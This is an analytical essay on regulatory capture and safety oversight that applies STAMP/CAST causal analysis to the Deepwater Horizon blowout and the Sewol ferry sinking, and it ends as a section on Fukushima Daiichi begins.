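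On 20 April 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon, a rig that BP had hired from the drilling company Transocean, was preparing to temporarily seal the well. A pressure test had suggested that the cement at the bottom was not keeping oil and gas out, but the crew attributed the readings to a "bladder effect" and accepted the test. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council found in *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) that the well began to flow when the crew replaced the heavy drilling mud with lighter seawater. Nobody noticed the flow for almost an hour, according to the Chemical Safety Board's *Macondo Investigation Report Executive Summary* (2016). The blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed for closing a well in an emergency, failed to seal the well. The explosions and fire killed 11 people and injured 17, and the well leaked oil for 87 days.

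### The structure Leveson presented to the Senate

In May 2011 Leveson testified to the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources. Her written statement, *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* (2011), diagrams the safety control structure for operations at Macondo and for offshore drilling in general. The hazard is methane surging up the well uncontrolled. The physical controls against it were the mud, the cement and the blowout preventer. People and organisations controlled these, from the cementer, who pours cement and gets feedback on the job's progress, to the companies and the regulator. Leveson leaves out emergency response and the design and licensing of equipment, which she notes had separate control structures.

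MMS approved companies' plans and issued drilling permits. Leveson told the senators that the agency could have used these approvals, "at least theoretically", to partly control safety in the Gulf. A permit is a strong control because the company cannot start work without it. But the company writes the plan that the regulator judges, so when the regulator approves it, much of the regulator's process model is the company's own description of its well.

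Leveson again lists individual self-interest among the things that can enforce a safety constraint. She says it worked in commercial aviation. Only a fifth of the public was willing to fly after the Second World War, so Boeing had to make airliners safer to create a market for them. She thought the link between safety and profit was less clear to offshore oil companies. The government's suspension of drilling in the Gulf after the spill made it clearer, because careful companies lost work along with careless ones and so had a reason to police each other. She recommended an industry body like the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear companies set up after the Three Mile Island accident and whose reviews affect a plant's insurance.

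Self-interest can also distort what an industry tells its regulator. The standard blowout preventer became less effective as drilling moved into deeper water. According to Leveson, the industry ignored many earlier failures and insisted that the design could not be improved, but engineers improved it soon after the blowout. She compares this with American refrigerator makers in the 1950s, who said they could not afford a latch that a trapped child could open. When a law forced them to change, they fitted magnetic latches that were cheaper and more reliable. In both cases the companies misstated what they could do, and a regulator who believed them would have required too little. Leveson concludes that regulators should create incentives to update safety technology. She does not discuss whether the companies believed their own claims.

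Leveson's testimony mentions migration under financial and competitive pressure only briefly, and says an industry needs controls that prevent the drift or at least detect it. Counting accidents that keep workers off the job, a common safety measure, would not have detected it at Macondo, because the Deepwater Horizon had gone more than seven years without one. Leveson warns that such injuries are easy to count but are a poor guide to the risk of a blowout. The regulator could therefore receive good, accurate injury figures from the rig while the well became more dangerous.

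Leveson also repeated her view that companies should be mainly responsible for safety, except in industries whose companies are "unable or unwilling" to take on that role. She thought at least some offshore drilling companies showed signs of a "culture of denial", in which managers dismiss credible warnings, but she did not say outright that the exception applied to their industry. Most of her recommendations would strengthen control within companies and the industry. They include safety engineers on every rig and a version of aviation's scheme for letting company employees approve work on the regulator's behalf.

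Inability and unwillingness call for different responses. A company that lacks expertise has some reason to accept help, but an unwilling one has a reason to look willing, and the regulator has to judge it largely from the company's own plans and reports. Leveson comes close to this problem when she criticises safety cases, which the presidential commission had recommended. In these documents, an operator argues that its installation is safe. She objects that their writers look for favourable evidence and overlook the rest. That is an honest error, but a company could also leave out unfavourable evidence on purpose, and the regulator would receive much the same document.

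Leveson was a consultant to the commission and told the senators that she had helped write its report, particularly chapter 8, so her testimony and the report are not independent of each other.

### Two analyses that used CAST

In her statement, Leveson presents a control structure and recommendations. She does not fill in CAST's four headings for each controller or conclude that the oil industry had captured MMS. Two later works applied the method to the accident. Tafur Muñoz's 180-page MIT thesis (2017), supervised by Leveson, uses a CAST analysis to make recommendations to managers and to persuade the industry that safety serves a company's own goals. *STAMP Analysis of Deepwater Blowout Accident* (Pereira, Morgado and colleagues, 2015) covers the whole control structure in six pages.

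Pereira and colleagues place Congress at the top, followed by MMS, BP as the leaseholder, BP's contractors, the drilling crew and the well. MMS controls BP through regulations, permissions, surveillance and fines. BP sends MMS accident reports, operating reports and notices of changes. Lobbying appears on the link up to Congress, as it does in Leveson's general diagram, but not on the link between BP and MMS.

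Their table has a row for each main controller. BP's responsibilities include obeying the law and sending operating information to MMS. This improves on Spencer's table for Bear Stearns, which listed no duty towards the bank's regulators. According to the paper, BP failed to meet MMS's regulations. It also mentions delays, pressure to cut costs and an "anti-regulatory culture". MMS had no rules for the particular conditions of deep water, and it accepted blowout preventer tests that did not match the conditions in which companies would use the devices.

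The table does not explain why MMS did these things. It lists the anti-regulatory culture only in BP's row, so a reader cannot tell whether that culture affected the rules or only BP's compliance with them. Pereira and colleagues conclude that the industry moved into deeper water faster than the safety controls adapted. This is a plausible case of migration, but the controls would have lagged in the same way if MMS had too few engineers, if politicians wanted it to lease quickly, or if oil companies had talked it out of stricter rules. The official investigations contain more evidence about which of these happened.

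### What investigators found about MMS

The conflict between revenue and safety at MMS dated from the agency's creation. The Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) traces it to 1982, when Interior Secretary James Watt wanted to expand offshore leasing and an official commission had just found that the government was managing its energy revenue badly. Until then, the Bureau of Land Management had collected the revenue and the US Geological Survey had overseen offshore operations. Watt combined the two functions in MMS. Gulf leases later became the federal government's second-largest source of revenue. The presidential commission, quoted in Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*, wrote that MMS had from the start a "built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling".

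The law governing MMS gave it two goals that could conflict. It called for "expeditious and orderly development" of offshore resources, subject to environmental safeguards. The Chemical Safety Board also says that MMS's activities up to 2010 emphasized revenue more than safety. It supports this broader claim with a statement by a member of Congress at a hearing, which is weaker evidence than MMS's legal mandate.

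MMS also lacked expertise. The Chemical Safety Board found that the regulator had too few staff for the amount of activity in the Gulf, and that the staff it had lacked technical competence and credibility. The presidential commission similarly found that the agency knew too little about petroleum engineering. A regulator in this position may be unable to tell whether a company's account of its well is right, even if the company is trying to be honest. Congress set much of the agency's budget each year, and the board worried that the political will to pay for enforcement would fade when demand for oil was high.

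The board preferred to have the industry pay for its regulation through compulsory charges. An oil company cannot choose its safety inspector, so these charges carry less risk of the influence that Spencer saw in credit ratings, where banks paid for their ratings and could choose the agency. Britain's offshore regulator began charging companies for its full costs in 1999. Consultants who later studied the change reported that most of the companies they interviewed saw no difference in how the regulator performed, while enforcement notices and prosecutions had increased. They could not establish whether safety had improved, because serious accidents were too rare.

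The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, criticised MMS in *Regulatory Blowout* (2010) for accepting assurances that a blowout was unlikely. Another advocacy group, Oceana, reports in *False Sense of Security* (2011) that MMS granted BP 12 departures, or exemptions from the regulations, for the Deepwater Horizon. One cannot conclude from the number alone that MMS was lax, without knowing what each departure allowed and whether it contributed to the blowout. Leveson points out that drillers must often change their procedures quickly as they learn about the rock, and that a regulator may be unable to approve every change in time.

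These findings belong in different parts of the control structure.

| Finding | Direction | What passed along the link |
|---|---|---|
| MMS had to promote leasing and enforce safety. | Down, from Congress and the Interior Secretary to MMS | Conflicting goals |
| MMS lacked staff and expertise. | Down, from Congress to MMS | Too little money |
| MMS accepted that a blowout was unlikely. | Up, from companies to MMS | Feedback that left MMS with a wrong process model |
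| BP obtained departures from the rules. | Up, from BP to MMS, then back down | Requests, then permissions |
| BP did not meet some regulations. | Down, from MMS to BP | Commands that BP did not carry out |
| MMS used the industry's own standards as rules. | Up, from the industry's association to MMS | The wording of the commands |

The regulator's successor agency also helped investigate the control loop that the regulator had belonged to. In a joint report published in 2011, the agency and the Coast Guard blamed BP, Transocean and other contractors for poor risk management, late changes of plan and a failure to respond to warnings. The World Resources Institute, an environmental research organisation, objected in *Government Report on Deepwater Horizon Spill Fails to Recognize Its Own Responsibility* (2011) that the two agencies had not addressed the government's part. The findings about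 the companies may well be right, but an analyst who relied on the joint report would have little to record about the regulator.

### Rules in the industry's own words

The American Petroleum Institute (API), the main trade association of the US oil industry, lobbies for the industry and writes technical standards. One of them, Recommended Practice 75, describes how an offshore company should manage safety and environmental risks. MMS had promoted this kind of safety management for many years, but the practice was voluntary and companies had not fully embraced it. In October 2010, six months after the blowout, the regulator made the practice compulsory.

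This was not unusual. According to the National Academies' *Changes in Offshore Safety Since 2010* (2023), the regulator typically makes API standards binding by referring to them in its regulations. A 2016 well control rule brought in ten updated industry standards this way, and a 2018 revision of the production equipment rules brought in another twelve.

An API standard gives the regulator information it may not be able to get elsewhere, such as the pressure a certain type of valve can withstand. This is close to feedback, because it improves the regulator's process model. The standard also contains decisions about how often a company must test the valve and what counts as passing. When the regulator adopts the standard, those decisions become the regulator's commands. The companies it regulates have then helped to write the control action, and the regulator may have learned nothing new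 about the state of any well.

An inspector can check ordinary feedback against the process, for example by testing a valve that a company reports is working. But no inspection can show that a rule requiring a test every two weeks should have required one every week. To judge that, the regulator needs its own engineers who could have written a different rule, and MMS had too few of them. An agency with little expertise has to rely more on the industry's standards, and is then less able to see where they are too lax.

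Leveson's general diagram does not show this step, because it puts regulatory agencies and industry associations in a single box, with standards and regulations both passing down to the companies. No arrow marks the point where API's text becomes a government rule. The diagram also does not show that an association's members are the same companies that receive its standards.

Many people were concerned that API was both the industry's principal lobbyist and a source of its safety standards. The presidential commission thought that the lobbying role compromised API as a source of standards. Leveson told the senators that having API lead the work might be a mistake, and said that even weak guidelines such as Recommended Practice 75 had failed to win consensus. She preferred the arrangement in aviation, where a private non-profit group called RTCA develops recommendations by consensus and the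 aviation regulator uses them as a basis for its rules. Companies would still supply expertise, but their lobbyist would not manage the process.

The Chemical Safety Board saw a serious weakness in the compulsory version of the practice, which tells companies to carry out activities such as analysing hazards and training staff but does not require them to reduce risk to any particular level. British law, by contrast, requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable. The board saw signs in the regulator's audits that companies in the Gulf were still aiming for minimal compliance. A company can more easily satisfy a list of activities on paper than show that it has taken every reasonable precaution, although Leveson's criticism of safety cases suggests that companies can produce paper arguments for that too.

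API's influence does not always weaken the rules. API adopted or updated more than 250 safety standards after the accident, and the National Academies found that federal regulations often lag behind the latest versions of API's standards, including the fourth edition of Recommended Practice 75. A regulator that refused to use any text written by the industry might have older and worse rules. MMS's adoption of API's wording is therefore evidence that the industry influenced MMS, but it does not show that this influence served the industry at the public's expense.

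### Whether the industry had captured MMS

Several facts support the charge of capture. MMS relied on standards written by the industry's lobbyist, accepted the industry's assurances about blowouts and granted BP a dozen departures from its rules. The Interior Department's inspector general also reported in May 2010 that inspectors in the agency's Lake Charles, Louisiana, office had accepted meals and tickets to sporting events from companies, mostly before 2007. One inspector had examined a company's platforms while negotiating for a job with it. The Lake Charles office did not oversee Macondo, however, so this misconduct is evidence about the agency's culture, not about the permits for that well.

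In "Captured by Disaster?", a chapter in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Christopher Carrigan, who studies regulation at George Washington University, disputes the usual conclusion. He argues that MMS favoured production because presidents, Congress and much of the public wanted it to. Politicians had created the agency to increase revenue and open more of the seabed, and they continued to support those aims. In his view, the disaster made the agency's earlier choices look like service to the oil companies.

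There is good evidence for much of this. Three weeks before the blowout, President Obama announced plans to open more of the coast to drilling. The pressure returned soon after the accident. According to the Chemical Safety Board, members at a House hearing in October 2011, called to discuss the official investigation of the accident, criticised the regulator's director for not doing more to speed up permits. In 2012, members of both houses questioned the director's successor about slow permits. One complaint was that rigs were leaving for Brazil, which resembles the warning that strict capital rules would drive banking business abroad.

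The National Academies committee reached a similar conclusion in 2023, finding no compelling evidence that MMS or its successor had acted inappropriately in overseeing the industry. That seems too generous given the gifts at Lake Charles, but it fairly reflects how little direct evidence there is that companies bought or improperly influenced particular safety decisions.

Safety management can help to separate the two explanations because the agency and the industry disagreed about it. MMS had argued for it for years while many companies held back, and a thoroughly captured agency would not have done that. Yet the practice remained voluntary until after 11 people died in the Deepwater Horizon accident. The industry largely got what it wanted even though MMS wanted something else, so it may have exerted its influence somewhere other than on the views of MMS officials.

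The oil industry could have influenced MMS indirectly, through Congress. Politicians from Gulf states had voters who worked in the industry, and they also heard from its lobbyists. Carrigan could be right that MMS was obedient even if lobbying shaped the instructions Congress gave it. Carrigan's account fits the evidence on MMS better than a story of corrupt officials does, but it does not establish how much the industry had shaped what politicians wanted.

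Each explanation leads to a different diagram. If companies steered MMS directly, the diagram needs an arrow for influence from the companies to the regulator, separate from the one for reports. If MMS was following political instructions, the important arrow runs down from Congress and the Interior Secretary and represents a demand for production. If lobbying shaped those instructions, both the companies' upward link to Congress and the downward link to MMS matter. Writing only "pressure for production" in the regulator's context entry would be correct in every case but would not identify the source of the pressure.

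The choice also affects the remedy. Direct influence by companies calls for limits on gifts and job offers, an independent source of standards, and engineers who can challenge what companies tell them. These measures would do much less to counter political demands, because an incorruptible agency would still issue leases quickly if the law and the Secretary required it to. To address those demands, Congress would have to change the agency's instructions or move safety oversight out of the department that collects the revenue. Carrigan adds in *Structured to Fail?* (2017) that dividing an agency has a drawback, because its functions may need to be coordinated.

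### The split of 2011 and the merger of 2026

The government responded mainly by reorganising MMS. It renamed the agency in June 2010 and moved revenue collection to a separate office that October. A year later it divided the rest into the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which handled leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which handled safety, so inspectors no longer worked for an agency that also had to sell leases.

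The Chemical Safety Board thought the separation incomplete. The director of BSEE was still three levels below the Interior Secretary, as the director of MMS had been, and reported through the same assistant secretary. The Secretary remained responsible for both production and safety, so the conflict between them remained at a higher level. The board contrasted this with mining and nuclear power, where Congress had put safety regulators entirely outside the agencies responsible for production. If political demand for oil was the main problem, as Carrigan argues, the Secretary could still pass that demand on to BSEE.

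The National Academies committee was more positive. It said that BSEE had a clear and focused safety mission, whether or not a conflict remained within the department. It also called compulsory safety management potentially the most significant reform since the accident. A third round of audits, ten years after the blowout, showed progress, although companies' commitment remained uneven.

Its findings on feedback were mixed:

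- **Audits.** Accredited outsiders now have to carry out the required audits of companies' safety management. An earlier National Academies committee had favoured trained company employees, who it thought would make companies readier to act on the results. BSEE chose outsiders, but the accreditation process was set up by the Center for Offshore Safety, an industry body that is part of API.
- **Incident data.** Companies responsible for 92% of offshore production voluntarily share data on accidents and near misses. They are a small share of the companies working offshore, and smaller ones are largely missing.
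- **Workers' reports.** Workers rarely report directly to the national database. Legal protection for whistleblowers has not improved since 2011, and BSEE says that only Congress can change it.

Companies also continued to influence the rules. In 2019 BSEE revised its well control rule in response to industry proposals. The revision let operators ask for waivers from a fixed safety margin during drilling and, in some circumstances, from onshore real-time monitoring. The committee thought the revision had removed unnecessary requirements and kept the important reforms, but the waivers give companies another way to negotiate the limits for a particular well, as BP did with its departures.

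The arrangement the committee assessed no longer exists. On 10 July 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order merging the two bureaus into a new Marine Minerals Administration (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). One agency again handles both leasing and safety, though the merger did not include the revenue office. Within a week, the new agency had issued a proposed notice for a lease sale of seabed minerals (Schuler, 2026, *Trump Administration Advances First Offshore Critical Minerals Lease Sale*). It also monitors offshore oil and gas operators during hurricanes, as BSEE did.

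Two days before the order, senior Democrats in Congress had asked the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, to examine the plan. *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (Northey and Stevenson, 2026) quotes their concern that the department was "collapsing the firewall" between development and safety oversight. It is too early to know how the merger has affected safety. Serious blowouts are rare, so even a few years without one would not answer the question.

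In late August the new agency's acting director, Matt Giacona, was preparing to leave for Halliburton, the contractor that cemented the Macondo well (Patteson, 2026, *Trump's head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton*). The move is not evidence that Giacona favoured Halliburton while in office, but the prospect of a job can affect how an official treats a company. Neither Leveson's general diagram nor the one by Pereira and colleagues has an arrow for this influence.

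## The Sewol ferry and falsified cargo reports

In South Korea in 2014, the inspectors who cleared coastal ferries to sail worked for the Korea Shipping Association, the ferry companies' trade body. On the evening of 15 April, one of them let the Sewol leave Incheon for the island of Jeju with 476 people on board, including 325 students from one high school. The next morning the ferry turned sharply and tilted, its cargo slid to one side, and water came in through doors with damaged seals. It capsized, and 304 people died.

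Kwon and Leveson analysed the sinking with CAST. Their 2017 paper condenses Kwon's 2016 MIT thesis, which Leveson supervised. The paper covers only the operation of the ferry and includes a table for only one controller, the captain. The thesis has tables for all the controllers and also covers the failed rescue.

The cause of the sharp turn is less certain than the state of the ship. Kwon describes two ways the helmsman might have made the turn but does not choose between them. According to Schuler (2025), in *Report Reveals Technical and Human Failures in 2014 Sewol Ferry Disaster*, a later report by the Korea Maritime Safety Tribunal identified several technical and human causes. But the crew already knew that the ferry recovered poorly from a tilt. Its regular captain, who was not on board that day, had told the third mate to turn by no more than five degrees at a time.

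### The limits and the load

In the analysis, the hazard is the ferry capsizing, and the safety constraint is that it must not capsize. Chonghaejin Marine, the ferry's owner, had bought it second-hand from Japan in 2012 and added cabins for 117 more passengers, which made it less stable. To prevent capsizing, the Korea Register of Shipping, a classification society that inspected ships on the government's behalf, lowered the cargo limit and required more ballast, the water carried in tanks to keep a ship upright.

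| | Limit before the conversion | Limit after the conversion | Carried on 15 April 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo and vehicles | At most 2,482 tons | At most 987 tons | 2,143 tons |
| Ballast water | At least 370 tons | At least 1,703 tons | 761 tons |

The ferry's load broke both of the new limits, though it would have met both of the old ones. Cargo brought in 70 to 75% of the ferry's revenue, but the conversion the company paid for more than halved the cargo it could legally carry, and the extra passengers the company had hoped for did not come.

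These were the main controllers:

- **The Ministry of Oceans and Fisheries** oversaw the bodies that inspected ships.
- **The Korea Register of Shipping** inspected the conversion and set the limits.
- **The coast guard's Incheon office** approved the ferry's operations manual, which the company wrote.
- **The Korea Shipping Association** had an operation officer at the port who checked each ferry and approved its departure.
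- **Chonghaejin Marine** set safety policy, and its logistics team decided what to load.
- **The captain and crew** had to check the cargo, the ballast and the lashing (the straps and bars that hold cargo in place), and report to the association.
- **Two contractors** loaded the cargo and lashed it.

### How the false figures reached the file

Before each departure, the crew had to give the association's officer a safety inspection chart. The third mate, who prepared it, described the usual procedure in court. On the night of 15 April, the report travelled as follows:

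1. The third mate marked the loading and lashing "good" and the life-saving equipment "perfect". She left the boxes for passengers, vehicles and cargo weight empty and gave the officer a copy.
2. The officer checked the load line, a mark on the outside of the hull, and approved the departure at about 21:00. Officers read the line through binoculars from an office 300 feet away.
3. At about 21:30 the ship phoned the officer with figures for the empty boxes. They came from the first mate and the guest services desk and were much lower than the real ones.
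4. At about 21:45 the officer wrote the figures on the chart and filed it. Nobody checked such records afterwards.

The third mate testified that she had learned this procedure from her predecessor and believed it was official. A new crew member could therefore pass on false figures as part of the job without deciding to deceive anyone.

The false cargo figures did not influence the officer's decision that night, because they arrived after the ship had sailed. The load line misled the officer instead. The figures did more damage over the long run, because they hid routine overloading from the association. The Sewol had made the round trip 241 times before. Accurate figures, even half an hour late, would have left a year's record of the overloading in the association's files, where a manager or a ministry official could have found it.

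### A correct reading of the wrong quantity

A load line shows how deep a ship sits in the water, and if the line is submerged, the ship is too heavy. That depth depends on total weight, but a ship's ability to right itself also depends on where the weight is. Ballast low in the hull helps hold the ship upright, while cargo on the decks above makes it easier to tip over. If the crew pumps out a ton of ballast for every extra ton of cargo, the ship floats at the same depth but becomes less stable.

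The Sewol's crew offset most of the excess cargo's weight by carrying less ballast. The ship carried 1,156 tons too much cargo and 942 tons too little ballast, so it was only 214 tons heavier than a ship loaded exactly to the new limits. Partly filled tanks added to the danger, because the water in them runs to the lower side as the ship tilts.

Nobody tampered with the mark, and the officer seems to have read it correctly. The first mate testified that he removed ballast to get the officer's approval, and he knew this weakened the ship's ability to right itself. The captain also knew about the practice. This is a clearer case of strategic behaviour than the chemical plant that overhauls its valves before each inspection, because the Sewol's crew made the ship less safe in order to pass the check, while the plant is at least safe on the day the inspector comes.

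The officers did enforce the load line. On 14 April, the day before the Sewol sailed, the same officer delayed the company's other Jeju ferry, the Ohamana, because its load line was under water. That ferry's captain also refused to take about 60 tons of heavy construction equipment, which the company loaded on the Sewol the next day.

In the thesis's table, the officer mistakenly believes that the load line was the only critical factor in the ferry's safety and that the ballast tanks were as full as they should be. The second belief makes the first more understandable, because an officer who knows how much ballast a ship carries can roughly estimate its cargo from its depth in the water. A single independent measurement of the ballast would probably have exposed the overloading.

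The officer had no such measurement and had not been told what the ballast should be. The company had left the requirement out of the operations manual, and the coast guard approved the manual without comparing it with the Register's certificate, because it received the Register's data only through the company. In each case, the company controlled information that an inspector needed in order to check the company.

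### What Kwon and Leveson left out

Kwon and Leveson start from CAST's premise that people have good intentions. They also exclude all intentional illegal control actions from the causal analysis, on the grounds that two official investigations had already dealt with them. Spencer's assumption that nobody at Bear Stearns had committed fraud had a similar effect, but she had no evidence of fraud, whereas Kwon and Leveson had sworn testimony that the ship gave false figures.

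The authorities arrested 399 people over the disaster and jailed 154. Kwon thought this search for culprits had done little to explain why people acted as they did, which was the reason for the exclusion. But the exclusion goes further than the assumption about good intentions requires, because people on the Sewol could deceive an inspector about the cargo without wanting an accident.

The analysis applies the exclusion unevenly. The list of events includes the phone call with the false figures. In the thesis, the table for the third mate, the most junior mate on the bridge, also lists those figures as an unsafe action, along with fictitious training records. The tables for the company's president, safety director and logistics team list no deception, although their business depended on the overloading.

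The CAST tables omit another deception described in the official findings. The Board of Audit and Inspection, the government's auditor, found that the Register had certified the ferry on the basis of fictitious documents from the company and its contractors. The stability calculation used a weight of 3 tons per container instead of 5.65. The Register allowed the ship 247 containers, which would weigh 741 tons at the lower figure and almost 1,400 tons at the higher one, well above the limit for all cargo and vehicles together. Kwon reports the board's finding in a summary of its audit, but the CAST table for the Register's inspector lists different flaws: the inspector trusted the company to obey the limits and pass them on, and did not check the lashing properly. A reader of that table would think the inspector careless or naive, and would not learn that the company had supplied false documents.

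### The company, the association and the ministry

The thesis's tables for the higher levels contain what remained after the exclusion. These are some of their main entries:

| Controller | Context | Unsafe decisions | Process model flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company president | Pressure to meet financial goals; nobody reported the overloading | Gave no order to stop overloading | Thought even loading would solve the problem and the old limits still applied |
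| Company safety director | Cargo was the main source of revenue; no serious accident so far | Overlooked the overloading; left ballast out of the manual | None |
| Association's officer | No means of weighing cargo; complaints about delays; reliance on voluntary compliance | Did not inspect cargo or lashing | Thought the load line was enough and the ballast was full |
| Association's manager | The association belonged to the shipping companies; Chonghaejin's managers complained about delays | Relied on voluntary compliance; gave officers no support | None |
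| Minister | Anti-regulatory culture; reliance on voluntary compliance | Did not oversee the company, the Register or the association | None |

Much of this is useful because it identifies weaknesses that could sink a ferry even if its owner were honest. Nobody had a way of weighing the cargo on board. The Register did not send its limits directly to the association or the coast guard, and the company never showed its loading plan to the people who lashed the cargo. The ministry relied on the company, the association and the Register to follow the rules voluntarily, and the number of association officers fell from 91 to 74 between 1995 and 2012.

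The explanation is weakest where the entry in the last column is "None", because no mistaken belief accounts for those decisions. The safety director had led the purchase of the ferry and knew the new cargo and ballast figures. He testified that he could not raise the overloading because cargo earned most of the revenue, and also that he had forgotten about the issue as time passed without a serious accident. Staying silent because of revenue is a choice, or at least a surrender to pressure, whereas forgetting is a lapse. The table lists the revenue and the forgetting as context, so it does not show which mattered more.

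The president's entry also depends heavily on his court testimony. He said he did not know exactly what terms such as "ballast water" and "load line" meant, or how serious the overloading was, but he admitted knowing that the converted ferry was unstable and that overloading would make it worse. In November 2013 the ferry had tilted about 15 degrees, throwing bricks and bottles against the walls. Top management, including the president, received a report of this, but nothing changed. The company's top managers therefore had honest feedback about the ferry's instability, even if nobody had told the president how much it was carrying.

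Kwon acknowledges that the testimony may give limited detail about motives. Many of the witnesses also faced criminal charges and had good reason to claim ignorance. An analyst who assumes good intentions and looks for mistaken beliefs may accept such claims too readily. The president may have been telling the truth, but his testimony is weak evidence that he simply had an outdated process model.

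The analysis concludes that the accident came from migration. The conversion had lost money, and management responded by cutting safety margins while still thinking in terms of the old limits. This account describes the company's finances well and explains why it wanted more cargo on board, but not why ballast was missing. The crew pumped out the ballast to hide the overloading from the officer, whom they expected to look at the load line, which makes it evasion as defined earlier.

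### A second STAMP study

In *A STAMP-based causal analysis of the Korean Sewol ferry accident* (2016), Kim, Nazir and Øvergård looked for the reasoning behind the decisions that led to so many deaths. They conclude that unsafe interactions among the system's components played a vital role. Kwon and Leveson take a similar view, and STAMP is designed to produce this kind of result.

"Unsafe interaction" describes the load line problem well in one sense, because removing ballast and checking a ship's depth are both ordinary actions that were dangerous together. At the English chemical reactor described earlier, though, no one planned for the computer's alarm rule to coincide with the start of the cooling water. The Sewol's crew deliberately removed ballast so that the ferry would pass the depth check, and had to do so again whenever it was overloaded. A new procedure would probably have fixed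 the reactor's problem permanently, but the crew could have looked for a way around a new check.

The agreement between the two studies only modestly supports their conclusions, since both teams used the same model on the same accident. Filho, Jun and Waterson (2018) compared four analyses of the Sewol, two made with STAMP and two with Accimap, a method that maps causes across the levels of a system. They point out that researchers rarely assess whether such methods are valid and reliable.

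### An association that inspected its own members

Kwon recognised that the association's officers were in a difficult position, because the association received much of its budget from shipping companies, including Chonghaejin, and the officers had little practical power to cancel a voyage. One officer had tried stopping the loading to examine the cargo, and the crew and passengers complained about the delay. He told his manager, who gave him no guidance. After that he stopped reporting overloading unless the load line was under water. The manager's CAST table lists the companies' influence over the association in a single line, as context.

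In *Capturing Collusion*, You and Park centre their explanation on that relationship. They hold regulatory capture largely responsible for the disaster and trace that capture to state corporatism, a system from South Korea's authoritarian period. Under this system, the state recognised one official association for each industry and gave it public duties and the right to speak for its members.

After a ferry sinking killed more than 300 people in 1970, the government wanted safety inspectors at the ports but did not want to pay for them. A 1972 law required the shipping association to appoint the inspectors and the ferry companies to cover the cost. The government later planned to apply an international safety management code to coastal ferries from 2002, but dropped the plan after the industry objected that the association's inspectors made the code unnecessary.

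Prosecutors who investigated the Sewol found that the association's managers had often reprimanded inspectors who tried to enforce the rules strictly. The prosecutors found little evidence of bribery, but ten of the association's twelve chairmen had held senior government posts, and officials who hoped for such a job had a reason not to offend the industry.

You and Park also say that industry lobbying shaped the rules that protected ferry monopolies and the decision to let passenger ships operate for longer. In 2009 the government raised the maximum age from 25 years to 30. The longer limit made an 18-year-old ferry a better purchase, but the Sewol was only about 20 years old when it sank, so it would have been legal under the old limit too. The lobbying over ship age is less closely connected to the accident than the inspection system is.

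The case for regulatory capture is stronger here than it was for the Minerals Management Service. The companies paid for their own inspectors, the inspectors' managers discouraged enforcement, and the industry used the inspectors' existence to fend off a stricter code. However, the officer who stopped the Ohamana was still willing to enforce the one limit he could see. The government also had its own reasons for the arrangement, which saved it money from the start. In 2011 it opposed a bill to move the inspectors to a separate safety organisation, which may reflect the industry's influence or the ministry's reluctance to take on the expense.

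You and Park's account explains the voluntary compliance that Kwon's tables treat as a starting point. Companies that had a say in how strictly the association inspected them would prefer to be trusted. You and Park's account does not explain how an inspector who looked at the ship could be wrong about it. The explanation for that lies in the load line and the missing ballast.

### Which recommendations would survive a dishonest company

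Kwon and Leveson's recommendations can be tested by supposing that the company still wants to overload the ferry and will lie if it can.

| Recommendation | Result if the company keeps lying |
|---|---|
| Give the association's officers a way to weigh cargo and vehicles. | It works if the officers, and not the crew, do the weighing. |
| Consider giving them a way to measure ballast. | It works if the officers take the reading themselves when they check the load line. |
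| Have the Register send its limits directly to the association and the coast guard. | The company can no longer hide the limits, but it can still give the Register false data for calculating them. |
| Allow officers time to examine the cargo before departure. | It works if they are willing to delay a ferry. |
| Give officers full authority to cancel a voyage. | It works if their employer lets them use it. |
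| Make the ministry oversee the association and the Register. | It works if ministry staff check ships as well as files. |
| Make the crew put actual data in the safety chart before departure. | It fails, because the crew can enter the false figures earlier. |
| Send out the cargo plan 24 hours in advance. | It fails unless someone compares the plan with the measured load. |
| Train managers and crew in stability and loading. | It does not stop people who already understand the danger. |
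| Improve communication between the association and the company. | It fails, because the company can send false information through a better channel. |

The recommendations that would work against a deceptive company let an inspector check the ship without relying on the company's word. The others would help a company that misunderstood its limits or communicated poorly. Chonghaejin had some of those problems, so training and clearer communication would have been worthwhile. But they would not have stopped a first mate who knew that removing ballast was dangerous and did it to get the ship out of port. The tribunal had already recommended the most robust measure, a weigh station on the quay, so identifying it did not require CAST.

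None of the recommendations would make lying or overloading more costly. The Board of Audit and Inspection had found that a 1983 change in the law removed the penalty for violating a ferry's operations manual. A company caught violating it might have to unload some trucks and sail late, but it would not be fined, so it had little reason not to try again on the next trip. Kwon and Leveson do not propose restoring the penalty. They also leave out the punishments and prosecutions that the board had requested, and write that the board made no recommendations. Kwon argues that punishment after a disaster teaches investigators little about its causes. That may be true, but the prospect of a fine can still change what a company decides to load.

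Kwon and Leveson would also have left the inspectors inside the association. They ask it to consider giving the inspectors full authority to cancel voyages, although they note that it belonged to the shipping companies. An inspector with that authority could still have had a manager who disliked delays. After the sinking, the government moved the hiring of inspectors from the association to a separate ship safety body. This removed the employer's conflict of interest, but an independent inspector who judged a ferry only by its load line could still have approved the Sewol.

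## Fukushima Daiichi and a regulator accused of capture

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake off north-eastern Japan cut the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant off from the electricity grid. The reactors that were running shut down automatically, but their fuel still gave off heat, and the cooling systems needed power. The main buildings of four of the six reactors stood 10 metres above sea level. A tsunami then reached 11.5 to 15.5 metres and flooded the emergency generators in the basements. Three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

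The plant belonged to Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which also promoted nuclear power. In July 2012 a commission of the Diet, Japan's parliament, concluded that the accident resulted from collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It described the relationship as regulatory capture.

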